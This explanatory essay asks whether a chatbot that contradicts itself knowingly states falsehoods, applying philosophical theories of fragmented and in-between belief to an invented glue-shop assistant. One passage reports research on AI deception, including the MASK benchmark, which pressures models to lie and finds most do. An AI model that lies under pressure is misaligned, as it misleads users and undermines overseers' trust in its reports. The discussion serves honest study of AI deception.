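# Fragmented and in-between belief as models for contradictory AI answers

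## When an AI system contradicts itself, what would show that it knew it was saying something false?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, sometimes state something in answer to one question and deny it in answer to another. People who notice this often conclude that the model knew the truth all along. That is a conclusion about the model's beliefs, and philosophers disagree about what beliefs are and how far one mind's beliefs have to agree with each other. Two of their accounts, both devised with human beings in mind, are directly relevant to such cases. The first is fragmented belief, in which a mind's information comes in separate parts that guide different behaviour. The second is in-between believing, in which a person has some of what makes up a belief but lacks the rest.

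In an invented case, a hardware shop runs an assistant on a language model. An employee types "Is Alder glue safe on food containers?" and the assistant answers yes. In a new conversation she types "Which of our glues must not touch food?" and the assistant's list includes Alder. The maker's data sheet rules out Alder for every part of a food container, including the outside, so the two answers can't both be true. The yes is false, and the question is whether the assistant knew that.

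### Why one question can get two answers

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write an answer, the software draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The user's text is called a prompt, and the answer produced by these repeated draws is called a sampled answer. Questions work as prompts because answers often follow questions in the text that models learn from. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next word, and "Darwin" is a likely one after that.

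A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 after the glue question would therefore answer "no" in about three conversations out of ten, and only the random draw would make those three different. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a model at any temperature above zero can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions, and sensitivity to context does not explain the inconsistency.

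A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the likeliest token. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition slightly changes the total, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When the order was fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. Measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggest that such variation significantly affects probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly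 affects those near 0 or 1, so it mostly changes outcomes that were already close. Answers can also differ without contradicting each other, as these did on Feynman's birthplace, since Queens is in New York City.

Chatbots that search the web vary much more. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity by sending 200 prompts 50 times each to every engine for two countries. Two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. Many such questions have several good answers, so a different first item is not in itself a contradiction, but with this much variation, one or two transcripts can establish little. When one item led the runner-up for first place by 40 percentage points or more, eight runs almost always identified the leader. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it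 only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time.

So the shop would have to ask each glue question many times, in fresh conversations, and compare the tallies. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports a similar comparison for 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, measuring how alike the answers were when the same prompt was repeated and when the question was reworded. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.932 for identical prompts and 0.962 for reworded ones, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.968 and 0.966. Rewording added no noticeable variation beyond what chance had already produced. These scores rate whole answers for closeness of meaning, and two long answers that differ by a single "not" might still score high, so the scores can't rule out contradictions. But the variation across identical prompts is the right baseline. If the yes-or-no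 question gets yes nearly every time, and the list question gets Alder nearly every time, then the contradiction needs some explanation other than chance.

### Belief, knowledge and knowing falsehood

To believe something is to take it to be the case. In the sense described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), believing doesn't require active reflection, and people believe that they have heads without thinking about it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, report a common view that beliefs are united by their role in producing intentional action. Philosophers disagree about what a belief consists of. Representationalists hold that it is a representation stored in the mind, which the person can call on when it is relevant. Dispositionalists hold that it is a pattern of dispositions, which are tendencies to act or react in certain ways in certain circumstances.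 A shop worker who believes that Alder is unsafe tends to say so if a customer asks, to reach for another glue when someone brings in a cracked lunchbox, and to be surprised if an inspector approves it.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, describe knowledge as belief that is true and especially well supported, and note that philosophers still argue over what else it requires. Carrying information is not enough. People can learn from a dictionary, or learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

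Hofweber and his co-authors think this worry applies to some language models too. A false belief is defective, but an internal state of a model trained only to predict text is not defective if it helps predict the text, even if it is false. They argue that further training that rewards truthful answers could make truth part of the standard for these states, and so turn some of them into beliefs. They concede that human raters can only reward answers they themselves think are true, so the training may not connect the states to truth as closely as the argument requires. Accusing a chatbot of knowingly saying something false assumes that it has beliefs of some kind, since a system without beliefs cannot say something it believes to be false.

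A statement is false if it doesn't fit the facts, whatever the speaker thinks. A shop worker who misreads the data sheet and tells a customer that Alder is safe is mistaken, but if she knows from the sheet that it isn't and says the same thing to make the sale, she is lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that the speaker believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it. A knowing falsehood doesn't require that intention. It is any statement that the speaker knows or believes to be false when making it, so an actor's line on stage can be a knowing falsehood without being a lie.

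Whether a speaker is lying depends on what they believe, even if that belief is wrong. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner has lied even though what he said was true.

### From "it said both" to "it knew"

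Let P be the statement that Alder glue is safe on food containers. The reasoning that convicts the assistant then runs as follows.

1. The system said P.
2. Elsewhere, the system said not-P.
3. P is false.
4. So the system had the information that P is false.
5. So the system believed or knew that P was false when it said P.

If step 5 is right, the assistant said yes knowing that it was false. The transcripts establish steps 1 and 2, and the data sheet establishes step 3. Step 4 depends on the contradiction recurring, because an assistant that chose between "safe" and "unsafe" at random would be right half the time without having any information about glue. Step 4 also needs the list to be selective, because an assistant that listed every glue in the shop would include Alder without distinguishing it from the others. But if the assistant reliably lists Alder and leaves out the safe glues,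 it is hard to deny that something in the system tells them apart.

Step 5 is a much stronger claim. It treats the information as a belief, which the dictionary and snow examples show is a further claim. It also assumes the system held that belief when it answered yes, although the evidence for the belief comes from a different question in a different conversation.

This would be harmless if the assistant were like a shop worker whose information is all available to her at once, whatever she is doing. If she can use the fact about Alder to list dangerous glues, she can also use it to answer a customer, so when she says yes, she is speaking against what she believes, barring a slip of the tongue. One philosophical picture of belief describes a mind much like hers. It treats a person's beliefs as a map, on which moving a mountain north automatically changes its distance from the coast. The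 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this picture makes inconsistent beliefs hard to explain unless the person has more than one map. Nothing in steps 1 to 4 shows that the assistant resembles this worker. A system that retrieved the information for the list question but not for the yes-or-no question would produce the same transcripts.

People reasonably treat assertion as a sign of belief. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though it could be true, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. The usual explanation is that to assert something is to vouch for one's own belief in it. So when the assistant listed Alder, it vouched for the glue's being unsafe, but it also vouched for its yes answer. When people contradict themselves, their actions often show which claim they believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai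 and Nanda, 2025) notes that it is easy to catch a language model asserting two contradictory things, but if the model only talks and never acts, it isn't obvious what evidence should decide which assertion gives its true belief.

There is also some doubt about whether asserting something commits a model to anything. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences like the one about rain. The models largely recognised the absurdity, and they accepted the same words far more often when a character was only reading them aloud from a worksheet. But their judgements about what a speaker must believe did not match what they would say in the speaker's place. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models appear to have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

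A numerical measure of belief runs into the same difficulty. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in P, meaning how strongly it believes P, from its answers when someone asks whether P is the case:

credence in P = assent ÷ (assent + dissent)

Here "assent" is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes, and "dissent" is the total for all the ways of saying no. If the glue assistant gave 0.90 to assent and 0.06 to dissent, with the rest going to evasions, its credence that Alder is safe would be 0.90 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.94. By this measure, the assistant firmly believed what it said, and step 5 is false. But the measure assumes the direct answer is sincere, and its inventors say it will not work for a model that has learned to lie. So the measure can't rule out that the assistant lied, and the list can't establish that it did.

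Researchers already use a version of the five steps, with safeguards. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first puts a model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false. It then asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. It attributes a belief to the model only if the neutral answers agree, and it counts a lie if the model's statement under pressure contradicts that belief. No model in the main comparison was honest in more than 46% of cases. The benchmark would not count the glue assistant as lying, however, because the assistant's answers to neutral questions already conflict, which would be recorded as "no belief". The assistant's contradiction is wording-dependent, meaning that its answer changes with the form of the question, regardless of who asks or what is at stake. The benchmark is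 designed to detect incentive-dependent contradictions, in which the answer changes with what the speaker stands to gain or is under pressure to say.

Even their careful version assumes that a belief found under neutral questioning is also there under pressure. Smith and colleagues think this assumption can fail. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to talk it out of the claim. They think the instruction changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an error, and the model did not know it was false. But when Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure, its account of whether it had lied matched their verdict in 83.6% of cases. This supports many of the verdicts, though it is more direct evidence of what the model can report afterwards than of what it believed at the time.

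Fragmented belief gives a reason to doubt step 5, because a speaker whose information is divided may be able to use a fact to answer one question but not another. So even if the assistant had the information that P was false, it may not have been able to use it when it answered yes. In-between believing gives another reason to doubt the step. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, by the philosopher Schwitzgebel, describes cases in which it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that she lacks it. If the assistant is such a case, it is not quite right to say that it believed that P was false.

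## What does it mean for a person's beliefs to be fragmented?

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis admitted that he had held three beliefs about Princeton that could not all be true. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. A street within 20 degrees of east-west and a railway within 20 degrees of north-south must differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, so they can't be roughly parallel.

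He explains that he never used all three beliefs at once. They belonged to overlapping fragments, and he used different fragments in different situations. The belief about the street's direction was in one fragment, the belief about the railway's direction was in another, and the belief that they were parallel was in both. When he eventually put the fragments together, he changed his mind and decided that both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

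Lewis told this story to make a point about classical logic, in which a contradiction implies every statement. Someone with contradictory beliefs therefore seems committed to believing that Princeton is in France. Some logicians wanted to change the rules to prevent this, but Lewis preferred to keep them and apply them to one fragment at a time. On his account, a statement is true according to someone's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. "Nassau Street runs east-west" was true according to his beliefs, and so was "the railway runs north-south", but the three statements joined by "and" were not, because no single fragment contained them all. He thought the same applied to other bodies of information that remain usable despite containing contradictions. He left open whether the separation comes from how the information is stored or how it is used.

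Andy Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), adds invented behaviour to the case. When asked on Nassau Street which way is north, Lewis points at a right angle to the street. When asked on the train, he points along the track. Wherever he is, he treats the street and the railway as parallel and walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other. If his beliefs were a single map that he steered by, no version of that map would explain all of this behaviour. Egan takes up the philosopher Seth Yalcin's suggestion that beliefs are more like an atlas. Lewis uses a page on which the street and the railway both run east-west when he is on Nassau Street, and a page on which they both run north-south when he is near the railway.

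In each place, Lewis acted as if he had a sensible picture of Princeton, but the picture differed between the two places. A single map containing contradictions would not explain this. It is hard to say how someone with a geometrically impossible map would get around, but he might give up or choose directions at random, and Lewis did neither.

### Why one person might have several belief states

Robert Stalnaker had a more general reason for allowing several belief states in one person. His book *Inquiry* (1984) defends a pragmatic account of belief, on which beliefs and desires together explain what a person is rationally disposed to do. This account doesn't require a single belief state to explain all of those dispositions. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) quotes his conclusion that these dispositions could "arise from several different belief states" at the same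 time.

Having several belief states also solves a problem with how Stalnaker and Lewis represented belief. They represented a belief state as the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, that the person hasn't ruled out. Suppose that in every world in the set, the power is out and a computer without power won't start. Then the computer doesn't start in any of those worlds. A person with only one belief state would therefore believe everything that follows from her beliefs, however long it would take to work out, which nobody does.

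Egan tells a true story about a friend from graduate school who was watching a film on television during a thunderstorm when the power failed. The friend went upstairs to check email on the computer instead. The friend clearly knew that computers need electricity, but the trip upstairs was deliberate and made sense only if the computer was likely to work. Both observations are consistent with the friend having two belief states. The friend had the information about computers and power cuts, but the belief state that guided the trip upstairs didn't include all of it.

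Egan argued in a 2008 paper, and again in 2021, that fragmentation can protect people from the effects of their mistaken beliefs. People form some beliefs automatically, from sources that are sometimes wrong. Perception is the main example, since people usually believe what they seem to see before they have time to consider it. Suppose a walker on an island mistakes a coil of rope for a snake, although her guidebook says the island has no snakes. If all her beliefs formed one system, she would infer that the guidebook was wrong, and might stop trusting it about the tides. If the new belief stays in one fragment, she jumps back from the rope but still trusts the guidebook about the tides.

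Egan compares a unified mind in which a badly supported belief governs everything with a divided mind in which it governs only some things. The divided mind does better in this case because part of it still fits the evidence. He thinks a student whose philosophy class convinces her that there is no causation may likewise be better off keeping that belief for the seminar room and relying on her ordinary beliefs when she plays billiards. But a barrier that stops errors from spreading also stops truths, as it did when the friend in the power cut failed to connect two pieces of information. Egan therefore concludes only that being unified is not always more rational than being fragmented.

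### Access tables

Knowing the fragments of a person's beliefs does little to help predict their behaviour unless we also know which fragment they will use in which situation. Two people could both have the two fragments Lewis describes but use them in opposite situations. Elga and Rayo's access tables add this information.

They begin with the example of reverse phone books, which computer hackers prized in the early 1980s. These books list the same names and numbers as ordinary phone books, but in order of number. A hacker who had someone's number could look up the name and use it to win that person's confidence. With an ordinary phone book, he would have had to read through hundreds of pages to find the name. The two books contain the same information and differ only in which questions a reader can answer quickly.

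People can often recall a fact when asked one question but not when asked another. Elga and Rayo describe Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden in flat 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with her name.

Elga and Rayo describe Jack with a table. It lists elicitation conditions, which are situations in which he has to choose what to do or say, along with the information he can immediately use in each. The table below includes only the two conditions that matter here.

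| Elicitation condition | Information Jack can use |
|---|---|
| Someone gives him a name and asks for the flat number | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives him a flat number and asks for the name | No relevant information |

To predict what Jack will do, one finds the row for his situation and works out which action would get him what he wants if the information in that row were true. If he wants to redirect a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, he takes it to 23-H, but if he wants to call a greeting through the door of 23-H, he can't greet her by name.

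We can't make both predictions using ordinary talk of belief. If Jack believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should be able to answer neither. Someone might reply that Jack has no belief until he hears a question, and that the first question makes him form one. Elga and Rayo ask what it was about his mind beforehand that made the answer come so easily. If the reply is "nothing", the account doesn't count his memories as part of his mind. If the reply is that he had a memory that only some questions could call up, the account still relies on the conditions and has only renamed them.

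The rows can also change without the person learning anything new. Elga and Rayo ask their readers whether any English word ends in "mt". Most readers have known the word "dreamt" and its spelling for years, yet they have to think before answering. Elga and Rayo suggest that solving the puzzle changes the reader's access, making a fact they already had available for answering a new question. A row also doesn't imply that the fact was already written down somewhere in the head. The logician Rohit Parikh compared this to buying books, where a customer who wants quick delivery doesn't care whether the seller keeps copies in a warehouse or prints them to order.

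For simplicity, these tables treat a person as either having a piece of information or lacking it. Elga and Rayo think it is better to work with degrees of confidence. Each row then holds a credence function, which gives the person's confidence in each way the world might be. The rational action in condition *c* is the one with the highest expected utility according to that row:

expected utility of an action in *c* = the sum, over all possible worlds *w*, of credence in *w* in condition *c* × value of the action's result in *w*

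This is standard decision theory except for the words "in condition *c*". In the standard version, a person has one credence function at a time and uses it for everything.

### The witness who contradicts her own sketch

Jack has information in one condition and none in the other. In Elga and Rayo's second main example, a crime witness has information in both conditions, but it conflicts. She confidently picks a man with a thin, bearded face from each of several line-ups. When she works with a police artist, she just as confidently produces a sketch of a man with a fat face and no beard. What does she think the criminal looked like?

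She sketches him without a beard but picks bearded men. Saying that she believes he had a beard wrongly predicts the sketch, and saying that she believes he had no beard wrongly predicts whom she picks.

No single level of confidence can explain what the witness does in both tasks. If she were simply unsure, she would hesitate, express doubts or decline to answer, and she does none of these. Suppose that a correct choice is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. If her confidence that he had a beard were 0.5, a bearded face and a clean-shaven face would each have an expected utility of 0.5, and she'd have no reason to prefer either in a line-up or in a sketch. Suppose instead that her confidence in the beard is 0.95 at the line-up and 0.05 with the artist. At the line-up, the bearded man then has an expected utility of 0.95 and a clean-shaven man 0.05. With the artist these values are reversed,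 so she chooses the bearded man at the line-up and a clean-shaven face for the sketch, as she actually does.

The two remaining descriptions are "she is confused about the beard" and "she believes both that he had one and that he didn't". Calling her confused is accurate, but both descriptions fit a second witness equally well, a man who picks clean-shaven faces from line-ups and produces bearded sketches. A detective who knew only that the two witnesses were confused, or that each believed both things, could not tell which of them would pick the bearded man. The first witness's table shows that she would.

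| Elicitation condition | Information the witness can use |
|---|---|
| Recognising the criminal by sight | He had a thin, bearded face |
| Producing a sketch of the criminal | He had a fat face and no beard |

The second witness's table has the same two entries in the opposite rows.

Elga and Rayo take much of this argument from Schwitzgebel, who applied it to cases such as Juliet's. Juliet sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but her spontaneous reactions are racist.

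### How finely to divide the conditions

A table with enough rows can fit any set of answers. Someone could give Jack a separate row for every question anyone has ever asked him and fill in his answer. The table would match all his past answers but wouldn't help predict how he will answer the next question.

Elga and Rayo's rule is to balance two requirements. The conditions should be fine enough to account for as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, and coarse enough to keep the description of them reasonably systematic. Jack's two rows meet both requirements well if he has the same trouble with his other neighbours. If he can recall a name from a flat for the people he sees every day, the table also needs to separate neighbours he sees often from those he rarely sees. That division is worth adding because it covers many neighbours, including ones nobody has asked him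 about. A separate row for questions asked on a Tuesday would not be worth adding unless the day affected his answers.

The rule doesn't yield a unique table, and Elga and Rayo leave open how much that matters. On one view, there is a fact about which table a person has, and the two requirements help find it. On another, a table is a model, and theorists should judge it by how useful it is.

The conditions have to distinguish tasks as well as places and times. Egan adapts Stalnaker's example of a shrewd chess player who can't explain what he does. In Egan's version, Ron plays excellent chess in the common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. He does both in the same place at the same time, so which information he uses depends on whether he is moving a piece or talking.

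Elga and Rayo make no claim about what in the mind links a condition to a piece of information. The rows of an access table need not correspond to brain modules or to parts of any kind. Elga and Rayo imagine a cantina full of drinkers from very different alien species. Two drinkers might have the same information available for the same purpose even though their minds work in entirely different ways, and an access table could record what they have in common.

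### Fragments as parts of memory

Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum's *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021) holds that fragments are real structures in human memory, separate stores of information that a person can access independently. Elga and Rayo avoid committing to this claim. Lewis left two possibilities open, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum's view is the one about storage.

They reject the picture of belief as a web, in which every belief connects to every other and a change in one place leads to adjustments everywhere. On their account, a contradiction inside one store sets off a process to remove it, but two stores can contradict each other indefinitely. New information normally changes only one store at a time. Copies of the same belief can sit in several stores, and the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to give up. They think beliefs about oneself have copies in nearly every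 store, which would explain why people will consider an expert's claim that 2 + 2 needn't equal 4 more calmly than an expert's claim that they are bad people.

They also propose, more tentatively, how the stores form. A person who visits a café called Bar Bert for the first time opens a new store with the café as its heading. If she learns the word "pusillanimous" there, the word goes into that store, and she will recall its meaning faster if someone first reminds her of Bar Bert. If a friend in a different café tells her something about Bar Bert, that information goes into a store for the second café. When she later wonders about something, she searches the headings before the contents.

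Research on memory could refute these claims, whereas Elga and Rayo's table for the same woman would hold whatever psychologists discovered about the mechanism. This difference is smaller than it looks, because Bendaña and Mandelbaum identify stores partly by their patterns of access. They see no important difference between a mind that has two databases but can open only one at a time and a mind that has one database but can reach only half of it. They say they have "absolutely no idea" how to tell poor organisation from a bad search. Experiments that record only people's answers are therefore more direct evidence about access than about storage.

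### What experiments on people show

Some evidence comes from a patient whom psychologists call D.F. When researchers showed her a slot and asked her to describe its angle, or to turn a card to match it, she did very poorly. When they asked her to post the card through the slot, she did it without error. She could use information about the angle to post the card but not to report the angle. Elga and Rayo, who discuss the case, add that people with healthy eyesight do something similar on bicycles. To turn right, a cyclist typically starts by steering left. Competent cyclists do this all the time, but most say the opposite when they explain how to turn.

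Experts can have the same problem within their own field. Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner's *Knowledge partitioning* (2000) reports two experiments in which experts predicted how bush fires would spread. The physics of these fires is complex but well understood, and the experts were usually accurate, but they also made some large errors. Lewandowsky and Kirsner call this phenomenon knowledge partitioning, meaning that how people use their expertise depends on context. Elga and Rayo cite the study as evidence of fragmented representations.

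Bendaña and Mandelbaum rely heavily on an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), who gave people 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message reported cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire had started. The next message corrected this, saying there had been none. After a ten-minute distraction, the participants answered questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly and what might have caused the toxic fumes. Of those who had seen the correction, 90% still referred to the paint or the gas in their answers, with replies such as "Burning paint." On average, they drew 4.9 out of a possible ten inferences that fitted the false report. Yet more than 90% of them recalled the correction when the researchers asked about it directly.

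Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that these people believed both the report and the correction, and that the type of question determined which belief they used. Their conclusion depends on their explicit assumption that relying on a piece of information in a real inference is enough for believing it. A participant who had no other explanation for the fumes might have written "burning paint" because the question called for a cause, without believing that there had been any paint. The experiment is good evidence that people can use a correction when answering one question and not when answering another, but it is weaker evidence that they hold two contradictory beliefs.

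Research on repetition has found a similar gap. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that reading a false statement made people more inclined to judge it true later, even when they could correctly answer a direct question about the same fact. Some people who knew that the skirt Scots wear is called a kilt became more willing to accept that it is called a sari. After one repetition, people judged about half of such statements true. Guessing on a true-or-false test would also give about half, so the effect may be partly that repetition made people unsure.

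Vul and Pashler (2008) twice asked people questions that nobody could be expected to answer exactly, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Some people guessed again straight away and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess, and averaging helped more after the delay. If people used everything they knew the first time, a second guess should only have added noise. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the guesses drew on different stores of information. Joseph Sommer and Tania Lombrozo (2025), in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, object that guesses about matters people know little about may not be beliefs at all.

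In a study of conspiracy theories, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) found that the more people agreed that Princess Diana had been murdered, the more they agreed that she had faked her own death. This once seemed to show that some people believe contradictory things, but the correlation can arise without anyone believing both. If most people firmly reject both theories and a few are more open to one or the other, people who score low on one will mostly score low on the other, which makes the correlation positive. Sommer and Lombrozo report that van Prooijen and colleagues (2023) found that the correlation came almost entirely from participants who rejected every theory. People may also endorse a conspiracy theory to show what they think of the authorities, which is another reason not to infer a belief from the answer.

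Sommer and Lombrozo then tested for contradictory beliefs under stricter conditions. The same person had to give inconsistent answers with no chance to learn anything in between, the answers had to be beliefs rather than guesses, and the person had to admit the inconsistency. In their first experiment, 500 people each answered one of four sets of three questions. In one set, the questions were, in order, whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether every mammal has hair.

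Half the design used this order, so people answered about whales before being reminded of the rule about mammals. The other half reversed it. Answers were inconsistent for 20.5% of people in the first order and 8% in the second. Both figures are conservative estimates, because people could answer "I don't know" and the researchers never counted that as inconsistent. When people saw their three answers together and could change them, those with inconsistent answers were much more likely to do so than those with consistent ones.

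A second experiment, with 274 people, tested whether people gave inconsistent answers merely because they had changed their reading of a question. It compared sets like the one about whales with deliberately ambiguous sets, such as "Do all ducks lay eggs?" followed by "Do male ducks lay eggs?" Among people whose answers were inconsistent, 42% blamed their own answers for the whale type, against 8% for the ambiguous type. But even for the whale type, 56% blamed their reading of the question. Only 8% of all participants gave inconsistent answers, chose to revise them and accepted that the answers had been at fault. Sommer and Lombrozo call this a highly conservative estimate. Even so, many apparent contradictions disappear when people explain what they took the question to mean.

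The effect of question order is what one would expect from an access table, since the same people could have used the rule about mammals if something had brought it to mind. Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that the effect supports separate stores. Whales, mammals and hair are all one topic, so if people sort their beliefs into stores by topic, the three answers should have been in the same store and the contradiction should not have survived. If each statement has its own store, the stores explain nothing. They think inconsistency needs no special explanation, because nobody could check each of their beliefs against all the others. People correct inconsistencies between beliefs that happen to come to mind together, and the rest remain. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that their stores depend mainly on where a person learned something, and that people may learn about whales in one place and hair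 in another. The experiment didn't test that, but it does show that people can give contradictory answers about dull facts without any motive for doing so.

### Are fragments only a redescription?

Aaron Norby, in *Against fragmentation* (2014), argues that talk of fragments adds nothing to the facts it is meant to explain. His example is Magellan, whose beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street are inconsistent in the same way as Lewis's were about Princeton. Magellan sometimes gives directions as if the two streets were parallel, and the fragmentationist explains this by saying that the fragment containing that belief is active at those times. Norby can find no account of what it is for a fragment to be active except that its beliefs are guiding what the person does. The explanation then reduces to the claim that Magellan is disposed to act as if the streets are parallel when he is disposed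 to act that way.

One could make the explanation informative by saying when each belief becomes active. Psychologists have found that this depends partly on how recently a person last used a memory, how often she has rehearsed it, and whether there is a cue. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it when given the letters "Sal". But Norby says that once the explanation includes those conditions, they are enough on their own and the fragments are unnecessary. He also doesn't think that fragments match the divisions psychologists have found in memory. A picture of an octopus may activate what a person knows about octopuses but not what she knows about spiders, though she may keep both in the same memory system. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* describes the danger as a dilemma in which fragments threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted".

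Elga and Rayo set their rule for dividing conditions with the worry about triviality in mind. They reply that a theory can explain by identifying patterns and showing that particular facts are instances of them, and that an access table does this as long as its rows aren't too fine. This seems right about Jack. We can use his table to predict which tasks he will manage and which he will fail, including tasks nobody has set him, and those predictions could be wrong. Norby could still say that it is the conditions that explain Jack's performance. Elga and Rayo can agree, because their tables consist of conditions and information, and they don't need a fragment as a further thing behind each row. But they can't explain why Jack has this table and not another. Norby's objection is more damaging to anyone who offers "it was in a different fragment" as the whole explanation of a contradiction.

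Norby's other objection is harder to answer by adjusting the rows. Suppose someone says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." The listener knows that the tooth isn't gold, but to keep the conversation moving he talks for the next few minutes as if it were, just as Lewis acted on Nassau Street as if the railway ran east-west. If believing something only requires acting on it in some circumstances, then the listener counts as believing that the tooth is gold, even though he doesn't. Elga and Rayo reject that requirement as too weak, and would ascribe a belief only to someone whose table predicts enough of the behaviour that goes with it. Still, Norby has a point that a single row doesn't establish belief, because it records only what a person treats as true in one kind of situation, and people can have other reasons for treating something as true.

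### An access table for the glue assistant

Access tables don't specify how a mind works, so they explain little about psychology, but this also makes them easy to apply to a system that works differently from a person. The shop could describe its assistant with this table if it has repeated both questions often enough to rule out chance.

| Elicitation condition | Information the assistant can use |
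|---|---|
| An employee names a glue and asks whether it is safe on food containers | Alder is safe on food containers |
| An employee asks which glues must not touch food | Alder must not touch food |

This makes the assistant like the witness, with contrary information in each row. But it might be more like Jack. Perhaps the first row should read "no relevant information", and the assistant says yes because it tends to do so when it lacks information. The two answers about Alder fit either table. To decide between them, the shop could ask the first question about its other unsafe glues. If the assistant calls them all safe, its yes about Alder is not evidence that it has any information about Alder in particular, and the second table is better. If it correctly rejects the others and approves only Alder, it has false information about Alder available for that question.

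The shop should also vary the wording, for example by asking about lunchboxes or jam jars. If the yes appears with only one exact sentence, a row for that sentence is the kind Norby complains about. If it appears whenever someone names a glue and asks for a verdict, the row describes a real pattern. Using either table also means assuming that the assistant is trying to answer correctly, since a row predicts an answer only in combination with the speaker's aim. On that assumption, the first row of both tables, which covers the question that got the false answer, lacks the information that Alder is unsafe.

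## What does it mean to be in between believing and not believing?

Elga and Rayo would ascribe a belief only to someone whose access table predicts enough of the behaviour that goes with it. Some people show much of that behaviour but not all of it, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks it is a mistake to insist that they either have the belief or lack it. He argued in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that such cases are common. In 2002 he set out the theory of belief behind this claim, and in 2010 he applied it to people who sincerely say one thing and live as if they thought another.

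### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, proposes that having a belief, like having a hot temper, consists entirely of having certain tendencies. A hot-tempered man, for example, reacts angrily to small provocations, gets frustrated quickly and takes a long time to cool off after a fight.

Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief tends to say so if a guest asks, and to go to the fridge when she wants a beer. These are behavioural dispositions. She also tends to feel surprised if she opens the fridge and finds none, which is a phenomenal disposition (one that concerns conscious experience). Her tendency to draw conclusions, such as that there is beer in the house, is a cognitive disposition. Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with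 a belief its dispositional stereotype. On his account, a person has the belief if she matches the stereotype closely enough.

The felt dispositions separate this theory from behaviourism, which tried to define mental states by outward behaviour. Galen Strawson imagined creatures that have beliefs about the weather but cannot act on them. If beliefs were only tendencies to behave, these creatures would have none. On Schwitzgebel's theory they can have beliefs, because they can be surprised by rain and draw conclusions from it.

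No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Even silently agreeing with a sentence isn't enough, since people sometimes agree with sentences they don't understand. The more of the dispositions a person has, and the more central those are to the stereotype, the more accurate it is to say that she believes. How close a match we need depends on why we are asking, so the best description of the same state of mind can change with our purpose. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but who isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We can say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620 if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, but we probably shouldn't if we want to know what she understands about American history.

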